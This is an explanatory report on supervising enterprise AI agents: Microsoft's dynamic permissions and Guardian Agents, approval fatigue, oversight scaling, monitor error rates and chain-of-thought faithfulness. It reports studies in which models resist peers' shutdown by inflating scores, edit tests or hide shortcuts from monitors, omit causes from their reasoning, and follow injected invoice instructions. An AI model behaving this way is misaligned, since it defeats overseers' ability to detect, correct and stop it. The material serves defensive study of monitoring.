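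A company can also choose the order of restrictions. Removing write access is in one way stricter than requiring approval, which still lets a change through if someone agrees. A company might therefore require approval first and remove write access only if the score keeps rising. It could also use other responses that Digital Matters lists, such as ending temporary access early or narrowing the data and network paths an agent can use.

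### Leaks from an agent that can only read

An agent that can't change anything may still reveal what it reads. EchoLeak, the 2025 attack that PECB describes, extracted private data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without needing to alter any company records. The invoice agent could do similar harm with read-only access by emailing one supplier's prices to another.

To limit where data can go, Microsoft lets a company block most network destinations, and Purview can stop agents from accessing or sharing sensitive content based on its labels. Microsoft says that agents inherit these labels and follow them.

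These measures should help, but a label protects a file only if it's the right label. The company also can't block every route by which data could leave, since an agent usually has to send what it reads to a model in a data centre, and an invoice agent may need to email suppliers. A company worried mainly about theft should probably cut an agent's read access at the first sign of trouble, instead of removing it last.

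### Work left half done

Stopping an agent can also cause harm. Suppose the invoice agent records an invoice as paid but loses access before sending the payment to the bank. The accounts then show a payment that the supplier never received. If the agent instead sends the payment first and loses access before recording it, the invoice stays open and another agent may pay it again.

The standard solution for changes within a single database system is a transaction, in which either all the steps take effect or none do. Transactions don't extend easily to a task that also involves a bank and an email account, because nobody can unsend an email. The developer has to plan for interruptions. One way is to give each payment a unique reference, so that the bank ignores a second request with the same one. Another is to hold changes in a staging area, as the *Kairos* proposal does, and apply them together.

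Microsoft's gradual restrictions let a security team curb risky actions "without necessarily ending the work", as EconoTimes put it. But losing write access between two changes still interrupts the work. Dynamic Permissions could cause the same problem if a task takes longer than expected and access expires before it finishes.

### Approval without attention

Human approval works only if people read the requests. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission prompts. It also described approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that these users were careless, but a person who almost always gives the same answer has little reason to keep checking.

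Suppose the finance manager receives 60 requests a day and one request a month is fraudulent. Over 20 working days, a manager who approves everything without looking will be right 1,199 times out of 1,200. Approving the one fraudulent request could cost the company more than the time saved was worth.

Research on browser warnings suggests that people's responses depend heavily on the type of request. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) studied more than 25 million warnings shown in Chrome and Firefox. Chrome users continued past 70.2% of warnings about insecure connections, but only about a quarter of warnings about malicious software and phishing. For Firefox users, the figures were about a third and a tenth, respectively. Connection warnings often appear on harmless sites with setup mistakes, which may be one reason people ignored them more often. The study is old, and continuing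 to a website isn't the same as approving a payment, but it is good evidence that people can take warnings seriously.

Microsoft requires approval only for higher-impact actions, which should keep the number of requests down, and a verified person must answer each one. Verification stops an attacker or another agent from approving a request, but it doesn't make a tired manager read the request more carefully. A sandbox can reduce the number of requests further, because the agent doesn't need approval for actions that can't do damage outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reported that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. The wording of a request probably also matters. A manager can easily approve a request that only says "Approve supplier update?" without thinking, while one that shows the old and new account numbers gives the manager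 something to check.

### Employees who already have too much access

The rule that an agent can't have more authority than its user is a weak limit if the user has too much. An employee who has moved from sales to purchasing to finance may have kept access to all three departments' files. An agent with the same rights could open all of those files far faster than the employee could.

Microsoft (2026) acknowledged at its November conference that agents inherit unnecessary privileges, and quoted a customer's warning: "If you're not doing it for humans today, you're going to struggle with agents." It has several answers:

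- Company policy can restrict an agent more tightly than its user.
- Dynamic Permissions looks for excess permissions in connected business applications and can remove them.
- Just-in-time access, which gives someone a powerful role only for as long as they need it, now covers some AI agents in preview.
- Administrators can write separation-of-duties rules, which stop one identity from holding two incompatible roles.

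The last of these suits the invoice agent. In Bradley's example, an agent may either create invoices or approve payments, but not both. A company that wants agents to do both jobs could use two, one for each. This makes fraud harder, though the rule wouldn't stop one agent from asking the other for help.

When Bradley tried the preview on November 17, it didn't support many types of resource, and some applications returned the message "Unable to check". An empty list of findings therefore doesn't show that a company's agents have the right access. Bradley called the feature another complex piece of an already puzzling system and expected almost nobody to adopt it in its current form. That was the preview's first day, so this judgement may not hold for long.

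### Compared with ordinary software accounts

Companies usually give a conventional program a service account whose permissions stay the same until an administrator changes them. A program that sends approved payments to the bank every night does the same things each time, so an administrator can list the permissions it needs, test the list and leave it unchanged.

An agent's needs vary more. Evoke Security's *Agent Risk Isn't Static* argues that what an agent can access may change even when its settings don't, because people keep adding data to its chat channels and mailboxes, and outside tools can change without notice. The point is sound, though Evoke has a product to sell. An administrator who gave the invoice agent access to a shared folder in May can't know what colleagues will put there in November.

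Temporary access also makes stolen credentials less useful. If the invoice agent needs payment access for 30 minutes on each of 22 working days, it has that access for 11 hours a month. A service account would have it for all 720 hours of a 30-day month. A thief who tried the agent's credentials at a random moment would find payment access active about 1.5% of the time. Temporary access protects much less against prompt injection, because the agent reads the attacker's instructions while it is working and its access is active.

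The main drawback is that access becomes less predictable. The same request may succeed on Monday and fail on Tuesday because the agent's risk score has changed, which makes faults harder to trace. Dynamic Conditional Access meets Nadella's call for deterministic controls only if the score is treated as part of the request.

An attacker could also exploit the score by sending a company invoices designed to make its agent look suspicious, stopping the company's payments at the end of the month. The company also has to decide whether agents should keep running unsupervised or stop working if the scoring service fails. Microsoft favoured stopping them in its stated 2025 policy, writing that agents it can't monitor "simply are not permitted to operate" in its environment.

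A company can combine fixed rules with a risk score. The rules can cover the few actions that would do serious harm, such as changing bank details or deleting live data, and the score can tighten access within those limits. The rules would still apply if the score were wrong.

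## Guardian Agents: AI systems that supervise AI agents

Microsoft's Guardian Agents are AI agents that investigate why another agent's risk score has risen. When an invoice agent's score rises, for example, the agent may have read an attacker's hidden instructions, or a clerk may have given it an unusual job. Guardian Agents are part of Project Perception, which Microsoft first presented as a defence against outside attackers.

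### Project Perception in July 2026

The July version had red teams of agents that look for weaknesses, blue teams that investigate them and green teams that repair them. The colours follow common security terminology (Directions on Microsoft, 2026).

Suppose a company has left an old test website online. A red agent finds that the site runs outdated software and holds a password that opens the customer database. A blue agent checks whether the password still works and whether anyone has used it. It ranks this problem above the same flaw on a site that gives no access to other systems. A green agent then proposes taking the site down and changing the password, after which the red agents can try again.

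Project Perception has a broader scope than MDASH, Microsoft's existing system of agents for finding flaws in software. According to Forrester's *Microsoft's Project Perception Announcement And How To Implement It Right*, Project Perception is meant to close security gaps as well as find them.

The agents are one of six layers in the design that Microsoft's *Rethinking security for the age of AI* (2026) sets out:

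- Signals and sensors collect records from computers, sign-in systems, cloud services and applications.
- Context turns those records into a map of how accounts, machines and risks connect, so that an agent doesn't have to piece it together from raw logs each time.
- Models do the reasoning.
- The harness coordinates the models and agents.
- Agents carry out the security work.
- Actuators turn an agent's decision into an action, such as disabling an account.

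Context is probably the most useful layer for supervising other agents. A Guardian Agent investigating the invoice agent could quickly find which supplier records that agent had opened and what else its account could access. Microsoft said much less about the actuators, and officials gave no specifics in July about how the actuators would work, according to Directions on Microsoft.

People can step in while the agents are working. *Project Perception Is in Public Preview. Now Comes the Evidence Test*, an article on the United Nations University (UNU) website, summarises Microsoft's August documentation. The system records each piece of work as a session, including what the agents did, what they recommended and who approved it. A user can read an agent's reasoning, reject its recommendation, suggest an alternative or stop the session. High-impact actions can require a person's approval.

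### The security model and its test score

Project Perception chooses among several AI models, depending on the quality, reliability, speed and cost each task needs. One is MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, which Microsoft developed for security work. In July, Microsoft was using it inside MDASH to find software flaws and planned to extend it to other tasks.

Microsoft reported that MDASH with this model scored 96% on CyberGym, a public test built from flaws in real software. It also said the combination cost almost 50% less than the version of MDASH then on the market. The 96% is an "any-crash" score, which counts any input that crashes the program as a success, whatever flaw causes the crash. For example, if a task concerns a fault in how a program reads image sizes, an input that crashes the program through a fault in how it reads colours would also count.

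Finding any crash is useful because an attacker may not care which flaw lets them in. But it is easier than reproducing one particular flaw, so the 96% isn't comparable with scores on that harder task. Microsoft also said its system beat competitors such as Anthropic's Mythos on the CyberGym leaderboard, but that comparison is informative only if crashes were counted the same way for each system.

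CyberGym also tests the wrong skill for a Guardian Agent. A system could be excellent at crashing programs and still be unable to tell whether an invoice agent has a good reason to open 30 supplier records. UNU makes a similar point about Project Perception as a whole, noting that a strong benchmark result doesn't show that a system can avoid false positives or safely make changes in live use.

According to Tadros, Microsoft said in November that its Triage Agent, which sorts alerts, could handle about 80% of the alerts in a typical Defender queue, based on an analysis of about eight million alerts. The figure measures coverage, not accuracy. If a company gets 1,000 alerts a day, the agent could take on 800. Misjudging 2% of those would mean 16 mistakes a day, and misjudging 10% would mean 80.

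Microsoft's *How TÜV SÜD and Insight Enterprises are using Project Perception* (2026) describes how two preview customers used the system to investigate security incidents. Such accounts can show whether analysts find the system helpful, but two customers chosen by Microsoft aren't enough to establish how often it is wrong.

### What Microsoft added in October

The October launch brought new playbooks and the Guardian Agents. A playbook is a repeatable plan that coordinates several agents towards a security outcome. Staff can pick an existing playbook or describe what they want. For example, a security manager might ask the system to investigate any finance agent that behaves unusually and stop it from changing payment details in the meantime. The software then selects the agents and the order in which to use them.

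Guardian Agents start investigating when an agent's risk score changes, and can recommend containment or apply it, Riley explained. They work alongside the blue and green agents, and the system keeps a record so staff can review why a risk arose and what to change, according to Lagonsin.

Microsoft hasn't published a detailed example of such an investigation. In the case of the invoice agent that followed hidden instructions, it might go like this:

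1. The agent's score rises after it changes one supplier's bank details and opens 30 other suppliers' records.
2. A Guardian Agent looks up the task and finds that the clerk asked only for invoices to be reconciled.
3. It checks what the agent read just before the change and finds an invoice containing instructions.
4. It concludes that an attacker has probably manipulated the agent, and either asks an analyst to isolate it or does so itself.

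A fixed rule could handle the first step and probably part of the last. The second and third are harder to write as rules, because they depend on the meaning of the clerk's request and the text on the invoice. The Guardian Agents may be most valuable when they clear an agent of suspicion. If the clerk had asked the agent to check every supplier's address, a Guardian Agent could recognise that opening 30 records was part of the job and spare an analyst the investigation.

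The main reason to let a Guardian Agent apply containment, rather than only recommend it, is speed. An invoice agent can change many bank accounts while an analyst is away. But a Guardian Agent that acts alone can also stop a harmless agent in the middle of a payment run. In July, Montenegro (2026) wrote in *Microsoft's Project Perception Bets on Agents That Act, Not Just Alert* that the product's value lay in autonomous action, where Microsoft was still keeping a person involved. The October version lets Guardian Agents apply containment on their own, within limits that people set.

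People still set the policies and decide which actions need approval and who gives it. Trent (2026), in *THE PROMPT for Microsoft Security*, expects security staff to spend less time repeating investigation steps and more time setting these limits and judging agents' reasoning. That might be a better use of their time, but it is harder work. An analyst who no longer investigates routine cases may gradually lose the practice needed to notice when an agent gets one wrong.

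### The problem of nested black boxes

Project Perception relies partly on the kind of advanced models that Gallot said companies can't trust. If these models aren't reliable enough to process invoices unsupervised, it is unclear why they would be reliable enough to supervise other agents. Windows Central highlighted this tension in its headline, writing that Microsoft planned "to fight rogue bots with more AI".

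Nadella had raised the same problem nine days earlier, with the warning that models checking each other can become "nested black boxes".

In the invoice example, the first box is the model that reads the invoices, the second is the harness that feeds it documents and carries out its requests, and the third is the Guardian Agent. If the Guardian Agent clears a change to a supplier's bank account, the finance manager knows that two models accepted it but can't trace either decision to a rule that someone could check. A written explanation from the Guardian Agent might help, but it could be wrong about what led to the decision.

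Guardian Agents also bring risks. To isolate other agents, a Guardian Agent needs an account with power over them, which makes it a more attractive target than the agent that handles invoices. An attacker who controlled it might stop a company's payments or let a manipulated agent keep running. To investigate an agent, the Guardian Agent may also have to read the same documents, including any instructions an attacker has hidden in them.

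Gallot's reasons for distrusting models could also apply to Guardian Agents. If a developer trained one to maximize a measure such as investigations closed per hour, it could learn to close them too easily, which is a form of reward hacking.

A supervising model can still be useful. Banks have one fallible employee check another's work, and the check helps as long as the second person catches some of the first one's mistakes. A company needs to know how many mistakes the supervisor catches, how many new ones it makes and how much damage those can do.

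### Replies to the objection

Supervising an agent is often easier than doing its work because the task is narrower. The invoice agent has to match 200 invoices, while a Guardian Agent may only need to check whether the clerk's request included changing a bank account. This should make the Guardian Agent good at spotting overreach. It should be less good at spotting a convincing forgery if it sees only the invoice, because it then has the same evidence as the agent that was fooled. Supervision also isn't always narrow, since an investigation can involve several systems and many possible explanations.

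A different model may detect what the first one missed. Under Nadella's principle of model diversity, no model should verify its own work. But Microsoft doesn't appear to have said which models run the Guardian Agents. In late November, its product page for Perception said only that the system chooses among frontier and specialised models for each task, and it described only red, blue and green agents.

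A customer therefore can't tell whether a Guardian Agent and the agent it supervises run on different models. If a Guardian Agent ran on an OpenAI model while supervising OpenAI's Codex, the two might share much of their training. The pairing of models might also change from one investigation to the next, because the system can choose a model for each task.

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had strongly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

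Correlated errors can make supervision much less effective. Suppose the invoice agent and the Guardian Agent would each miss 10% of forged invoices. If their errors are independent, 1% of forgeries get past both. If the Guardian Agent misses half of the forgeries that fool the invoice agent, 5% do. The Guardian Agent still halves the losses in that case, but a company that assumed independence would expect a 90% reduction.

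The fixed restrictions that Dynamic Conditional Access imposes should apply even if the Guardian Agents notice nothing wrong. This is the best reply to the objection, because the company's safety then doesn't depend entirely on the supervising model's judgement. Nadella ends his essay with a similar point, that the most trustworthy system will be "the one that enables us to trust the model the least".

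Guardian Agents would benefit companies most if they could reduce another agent's access but never increase it. A faulty Guardian Agent could then interrupt work, which may be expensive, but it couldn't give a manipulated agent more access. Microsoft's descriptions mention containment but don't make clear whether a Guardian Agent can also restore access. Customers should find out, because a supervisor that can lift restrictions weakens the fixed controls beneath it.

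**Human policy.** People set the limits in advance and approve high-impact actions. Neely (2026), in *Microsoft warns customers not to trust the AI it sells*, advises executives to ask who can stop any agent that can take important actions, and whether that person answers to the company or to its supplier. A company that writes its own approval rules has a reasonable answer. Human approval offers less protection if the approver sees only the Guardian Agent's summary, since a mistaken summary will probably lead to a mistaken approval.

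### How oversight changes as the supervised model improves

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2025) measured how well weaker AI models can oversee stronger ones. It treated oversight as a contest in which one model tries to get away with something and another tries to stop it. The four games it used were Debate, the bluffing game Mafia, a simulation called Wargames, and a game in which one model hid a deliberate flaw in code and the overseer had to find it.

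The study measured ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess. In the standard formula, a player rated *d* points below an opponent wins with this probability:

*chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d/400))*

A player 400 points behind therefore wins about one time in 11. Oversight doesn't have to follow this formula directly, because general ability may help a model more at hiding a flaw than at finding one, or the reverse. So the researchers estimated how much general ability helped each side in each game.

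They then estimated how often oversight would succeed when the overseen model was 400 points stronger in general ability. The estimates allow for a chain in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. The estimated success rates were 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the code game and 9.4% in Wargames, and they fell further for stronger systems.

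These figures don't predict how often a Guardian Agent would succeed. The models are now old. One side in the games always tried to deceive the other, while most invoice agents that go wrong are mistaken, overeager or manipulated. A Guardian Agent also has advantages that the overseers lacked, including records from outside the agent and the power to freeze the agent during an investigation.

The trend matters more than the exact rates because companies can replace the model behind a coding agent within days of a new release, and a supervisor that stays the same will fall behind. Cost could widen the gap, because Microsoft uses smaller specialised models partly to make Project Perception affordable to run continuously. A small model with good records may supervise an invoice agent well, but it would probably have more trouble with an expert coding agent that was trying to hide something.

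### Results from monitors in everyday use

Anthropic has published error rates for a system that does a job similar to a Guardian Agent's. Claude Code's auto mode, introduced in March 2026, uses an AI classifier to decide whether the coding agent may take an action without asking the user. The classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, used a quick first check to flag possible problems and a slower second check to reason about the flagged actions and decide whether to block them.

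Anthropic tested it on 10,000 real actions, 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

| Measure | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it also let through some actions that the first check had correctly flagged. For a coding agent that takes 10,000 actions, it would reduce wrong interruptions from about 850 to about 40. Few people would tolerate 850, so the tradeoff probably makes sense for everyday programming. It makes less sense for actions such as deleting a live database, where a single miss could do more harm than all the interruptions.

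The 17% is also uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Still, these were real mistakes by agents doing ordinary work, so they are more relevant to a Guardian Agent than results from a game or a hacking test.

The classifier also shows how a supervisor can avoid depending on the agent's own account. It received the user's requests and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages the agent had read. The agent therefore couldn't persuade it to approve something, and an instruction hidden in a document was less likely to reach it. But the classifier also lacked some of the context that would explain an unusual action. A Guardian Agent that has to work out why a score rose may need to read more, which would leave it more exposed to manipulation.

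OpenAI's *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment* (2026) describes a monitor running on GPT-5.4 Thinking that reviews employees' sessions with the company's coding agents, usually within 30 minutes of a session ending. Over five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 conversations led to alerts of moderate severity, and none led to alerts at the highest level.

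Those numbers could mean either that serious misbehaviour was rare among the agents the monitor watched or that the monitor rarely recognised it, and it is impossible to tell which from alert counts alone. OpenAI also said the monitor had flagged the problems that employees reported themselves. That is encouraging, but it doesn't give a detection rate, because employees can report only what they notice.

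A review half an hour later is useful for finding patterns and improving an agent, but it can't stop a command that does its damage in a second. Supervision also depends on which agents are monitored. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running in OpenAI's security tests, outside the workloads OpenAI was watching most closely. Guardian Agents have the same weakness, because an agent that Microsoft's tools haven't discovered has no risk score to trigger an investigation.

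### Whether models go easy on each other

A supervisor could also be biased towards the agent it supervises. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had models judge their own news summaries alongside those written by other models and people. The models tended to rate their own summaries higher, even where human judges found the quality equal. Training models to recognise their own writing better strengthened this preference.

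Rating summaries is very different from investigating a security incident, and the models were much weaker than today's. But the result is a good reason not to have a model judge work by another copy of itself, especially where the judgement is a matter of opinion. A reviewer can check a log to see whether an invoice agent changed a bank account, but judging whether the change was reasonable leaves more room for bias.

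*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter, Crispino, Siu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would protect each other from being shut down. The models read about their past dealings with another model, then did office-like tasks that could lead to its removal. Some inflated the other model's scores or interfered with its shutdown process, though nobody had told them to protect it.

This is close to a Guardian Agent's job, which also involves gathering evidence that may lead to another agent's isolation. But the researchers built the situations to draw out this behaviour, so the experiments can't show how common it would be in a real company. The notes about past dealings may also have nudged the models towards protecting the other model. A company can reduce the risk by keeping Guardian Agents from exchanging messages with the agents they supervise, and by having fixed software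 carry out a shutdown once someone has ordered it.

### What this implies for Guardian Agents

Microsoft doesn't appear to have published a detection rate or a false positive rate for Guardian Agents, so the best available guide is how other monitors perform. Their results suggest that Guardian Agents could be quite good at sorting alerts. In the earlier example, a company's risk score produced 9.5 real alerts and about 100 false ones in a month. If a Guardian Agent sorted them as well as Anthropic's second check sorted the actions its first check flagged, it would contain an agent in about 8.5 of the real cases and about five of the false ones. Nearly two thirds of its interventions would be justified, although only 9% of the alerts were real.

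That would save the security team a lot of work, but it wouldn't help with harmful cases the score missed. If the score rises in only 60% of harmful cases and the Guardian Agents act correctly in 89% of those, the system stops about 53% of harmful cases. Even perfect Guardian Agents would stop only 60%. A company worried about missed cases would gain more from a better score, or from having the Guardian Agents also examine a random sample of agents whose scores haven't changed.

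The evidence gives much less reason to rely on Guardian Agents against a highly capable agent that is deliberately hiding what it does. Engels and colleagues' results suggest that supervision gets harder as the supervised model becomes more capable than its supervisor, and a company can't easily judge that gap without knowing which model is supervising. For such agents, companies have to rely mainly on limiting what the agents can access.

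Customers can collect some of the missing figures themselves. A customer could start by letting the Guardian Agents only recommend containment, and have analysts judge each case before seeing the recommendation. After a few months, the customer would know how often the analysts and agents disagreed and which had been right. It could then let the Guardian Agents apply the milder restrictions on their own. It would need to repeat part of the test whenever Microsoft changed the supervising model, so Microsoft would have to tell customers about each change.

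## Microsoft's call to see why an agent acts

A Guardian Agent can see that an invoice agent opened 30 supplier records, but it usually has to infer the reason. Lagonsin reported that current security tools can observe what agents do, and Gallot wants future tools to judge whether an action fits the intent of the task. For that, security teams would need to see the reasoning behind a model's decisions as well as its inputs and outputs. EconoTimes noted that Microsoft gave no date for this. Microsoft expects such access to improve containment rather than replace it, and to make agents' decisions easier to trace.

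In the attack on Hugging Face, the company's log showed much of what the agents had done. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research learned why from the agents' written reasoning, which they read at OpenAI.

Knowing why an agent acted also helps a company choose the right remedy. The company should probably freeze a payment to a changed bank account whatever the cause, but its next step depends on whether the invoice agent obeyed hidden text, misread a request or did what a clerk asked.

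Nadella is more insistent in his essay than Gallot is in the post. He calls transparency of a model's chain of thought "a non-negotiable", but concedes that it is not "sufficient or dependable", because nobody yet knows how to make models' outputs consistently faithful. Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. The two statements are compatible because a company can insist on reading the reasoning without relying on it.

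### What customers can see

Developers give customers a model's full reasoning, a summary of it, or none of it. The table lists the policies that the main developers set in 2024 and 2025. A developer can change its policy with any new model, so a company has to check the terms for each model it uses.

| Developer | What customers could see |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, models it hosts | No raw reasoning since o1 in September 2024; later, an optional summary |
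| Anthropic | Full reasoning in Claude 3.7 Sonnet; from Claude 4 in May 2025, a summary of longer reasoning, with full access by arrangement |
| Google | Full reasoning in its AI Studio tool until May 2025, then summaries |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, open-weight reasoning models | Full reasoning |
| OpenAI, open-weight gpt-oss models | Full reasoning |

Anyone can download an open-weight model, and a company that runs one itself can store the model's full reasoning next to the log of the agent's actions. With a hosted model, the company and its security products get only what the provider sends. Some of Microsoft's own controls don't use reasoning at all. One checks each request an agent makes to use a tool, but not the model's reasoning between requests.

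A summary of a model's reasoning can leave out the most useful part. When Google made its change, developers complained on its forum in a thread called *Massive Regression*. One wrote that, when reading a model's reasoning, they often noticed it had subtly misunderstood the question or failed to process a document. An invoice agent's raw reasoning might show that it couldn't open the second page and decided to assume the total was correct. If the clerk reads only a summary stating that the agent checked the total, they will miss the problem.

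### Why developers withhold it

OpenAI explained its policy when it released o1. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought.

The competitive reason is strong, because a rival can train its own model on another model's reasoning. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained an openly available model on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. The training took only 26 minutes on 16 high-end chips, and the resulting model beat an early version of o1 on competition mathematics. Microsoft used the same technique to train Phi-4-reasoning, an open-weight model it released in 2025, on reasoning examples from OpenAI's o3-mini.

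Monitoring is a less obvious reason to hide a model's reasoning. OpenAI argued that the reasoning is useful to a monitor only if the model can write it freely, so the company shouldn't train the reasoning to follow content policies or please users. Reasoning that hasn't been trained this way may contain offensive or dangerous material, which OpenAI doesn't want to show customers. When Anthropic made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning visible, it raised a similar concern that a model may learn to hide some of its thoughts if it learns in training that people will read them. Anthropic also warned that attackers could study the reasoning to find ways around a model's safeguards.

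These are good reasons not to publish raw reasoning to everyone, but weaker reasons to deny it to a bank that wants to investigate its own agent and will sign a contract not to train on the text. A provider could also run the monitor itself and send the customer only the verdict. That would protect the provider's secrets, but the customer would again be relying on the provider's assurances, which Nadella says it can't do.

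### Neuralese

Nadella also writes that "neuralese" can't justify opaque reasoning. The term means reasoning in a model's internal numbers, which people can't read. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) used it for the strings of numbers that cooperating AI agents learned to send each other.

A language model always computes with such numbers. When it reasons in text, it turns the result of each step into a token, which is a word or part of a word, and uses that token as input for the next step. With neuralese, it would skip the token and feed the numbers straight back in. This appeals to developers because the numbers can carry much more information. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits. A list of 4,000 16-bit numbers can hold 64,000 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much, although a model wouldn't use all of it.

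Hao, Sukhbaatar, Su and colleagues (2024) tried this with a small model in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. On a logic test that requires planning, the model scored 97.0% when it reasoned in numbers and 77.5% when it reasoned in text, and reasoning in numbers took less than a third as many steps. On school mathematics, it scored 34.1% when it reasoned in numbers and 42.9% when it reasoned in text.

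Google and OpenAI both described monitoring written reasoning in 2026, so at least some of their recent models still produce it. If a competitor gained a large advantage from neuralese, they would face pressure to follow. Reasoning can also become harder to read while a model still writes in words. In tests by Apollo Research and OpenAI in 2025, o3's reasoning used words such as "vantage" and "marinade" in ways that readers couldn't reliably interpret. A rule requiring only text would not guarantee that a security analyst could understand it.

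### How often written reasoning reveals the cause

In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) measured faithfulness by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is C. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

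One of the hints was presented as information from unauthorised access to the system. Claude's reasoning mentioned using it in 41% of cases and R1's in 19%, so a security team reading the reasoning would have missed most of the cases where the models used it. Claude's unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than its faithful reasoning, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

The researchers also trained a model in six settings where it could earn rewards by following hints to wrong answers. It learned to follow the hints on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the settings it mentioned them less than 2% of the time. These models are old, and newer ones may mention hints more often. The experiment still shows that a model can write pages of plausible reasoning without mentioning what determined its answer.

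Asking an agent to explain itself afterwards is probably even less reliable. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. The model correctly answered 95, but when the researchers asked how it had done so, it described carrying the one. That explanation came from what people write about addition, not from the steps the model had used.

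Yudkowsky (2026), in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, argues more broadly that the part of an AI that talks to users does not control what the AI does. He compares it with the German ambassador in Moscow in 1941, who gave friendly reassurances and learned of the invasion only hours beforehand. On this view, an agent's apology for overstepping may be sincere and still be no guide to what the agent will do next. Yudkowsky bases this on personal observation of recent models, not measurements, but it is a good reason to judge the invoice agent by its records rather than its apologies.

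### How much it helps a monitor

Written reasoning can be very useful even when it is incomplete. In OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to look for cheating by a more capable model on programming tasks. GPT-4o caught 60% of the cheating when given only the model's actions and 95% when given its reasoning as well.

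Anthropic's low figures came from a different kind of task, so they don't necessarily conflict with this result. A model can follow a hint in a multiple-choice question without working anything out, so it doesn't need to write the hint down. Cheating on a programming task takes several steps, which the model often has to plan in writing. Emmons, Jenner, Elson and colleagues (2025) tested this idea at Google DeepMind in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. When a task was difficult enough to require written reasoning, models struggled to hide their intentions unless they had substantial help, such as detailed instructions for evading the monitor.

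Reading an invoice agent's reasoning should therefore help most with a long, complicated fraud and least with a single bad judgement. For example, an agent that prefers one supplier because of a sentence in an email may never write that reason down.

Reasoning can also mislead a monitor. In *CoT Red-Handed*, Arnav, Bernabeu-Pérez, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2025) found that reading an agent's reasoning helped monitors detect subtle sabotage, but that a plausible excuse could make them overlook more obvious sabotage. Similarly, Anthropic's monitors accepted Mythos 5's conclusion that its targets weren't real. The best monitor in *CoT Red-Handed* scored the reasoning and the actions separately and combined the scores. In the subtle cases, it caught about twice as much sabotage as a monitor that saw only actions.

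A company could copy that arrangement by raising the invoice agent's risk score when its reasoning looks suspicious, but it should never cancel an alert about a changed bank account just because the reasoning sounds innocent.

### Google's accidental penalty

The value of written reasoning also depends on how the developer trains the model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which Google published in October 2026, describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. After the penalty, anyone searching the reasoning for shortcuts would have missed more than a third of them.

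The earlier example of a coding agent that can edit its tests shows the incentive. Honest work earned 8.5 points on average, and editing the tests earned 10. If the developer deducts 5 points whenever the reasoning mentions the edit, an agent that edits the tests and writes about it gets 5. An agent that edits them silently still gets 10, so silent cheating remains the highest-scoring choice.

Baker and colleagues had seen the same effect in a deliberate experiment. When they penalised a model for reasoning that their monitor flagged, the model cheated somewhat less at first. With more training it went back to cheating at a high rate, but its reasoning no longer contained anything the monitor could detect. Google's account shows that a developer can cause this by mistake while training a commercial model. Google gave it as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

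Training an agent on the results of monitoring can create this problem, but only reading its reasoning doesn't, because reading doesn't change the model. Suppose an invoice agent takes 100 improper shortcuts and mentions 80 of them in its reasoning. A monitor blocks those 80 tasks, and the company later trains the next version of the agent on the completed tasks. The only improper shortcuts left in the training examples are the 20 that the agent didn't mention, so the new version can learn to take shortcuts without mentioning them. The company should keep some monitors out of training and compare their findings with evidence from outside the model, such as bank records.

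### What Microsoft's proposal leaves open

Microsoft's request doesn't appear to address the effect of training. Gallot asks developers to reveal more of their models' reasoning, and Nadella warns that the reasoning may be unfaithful, but neither asks developers not to penalise it in training. Greater access could even make the problem worse, because developers will be tempted to train away any embarrassing remarks in an agent's reasoning that customers complain about.

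*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025), which had authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, offered a better basis for a request. It recommended that developers measure how well monitors can read their models' reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train and release a model. Microsoft buys and resells enough models to ask for this in its contracts. A customer would learn more from the results than from the raw text alone, because the customer can't see what a model has learned to leave out.

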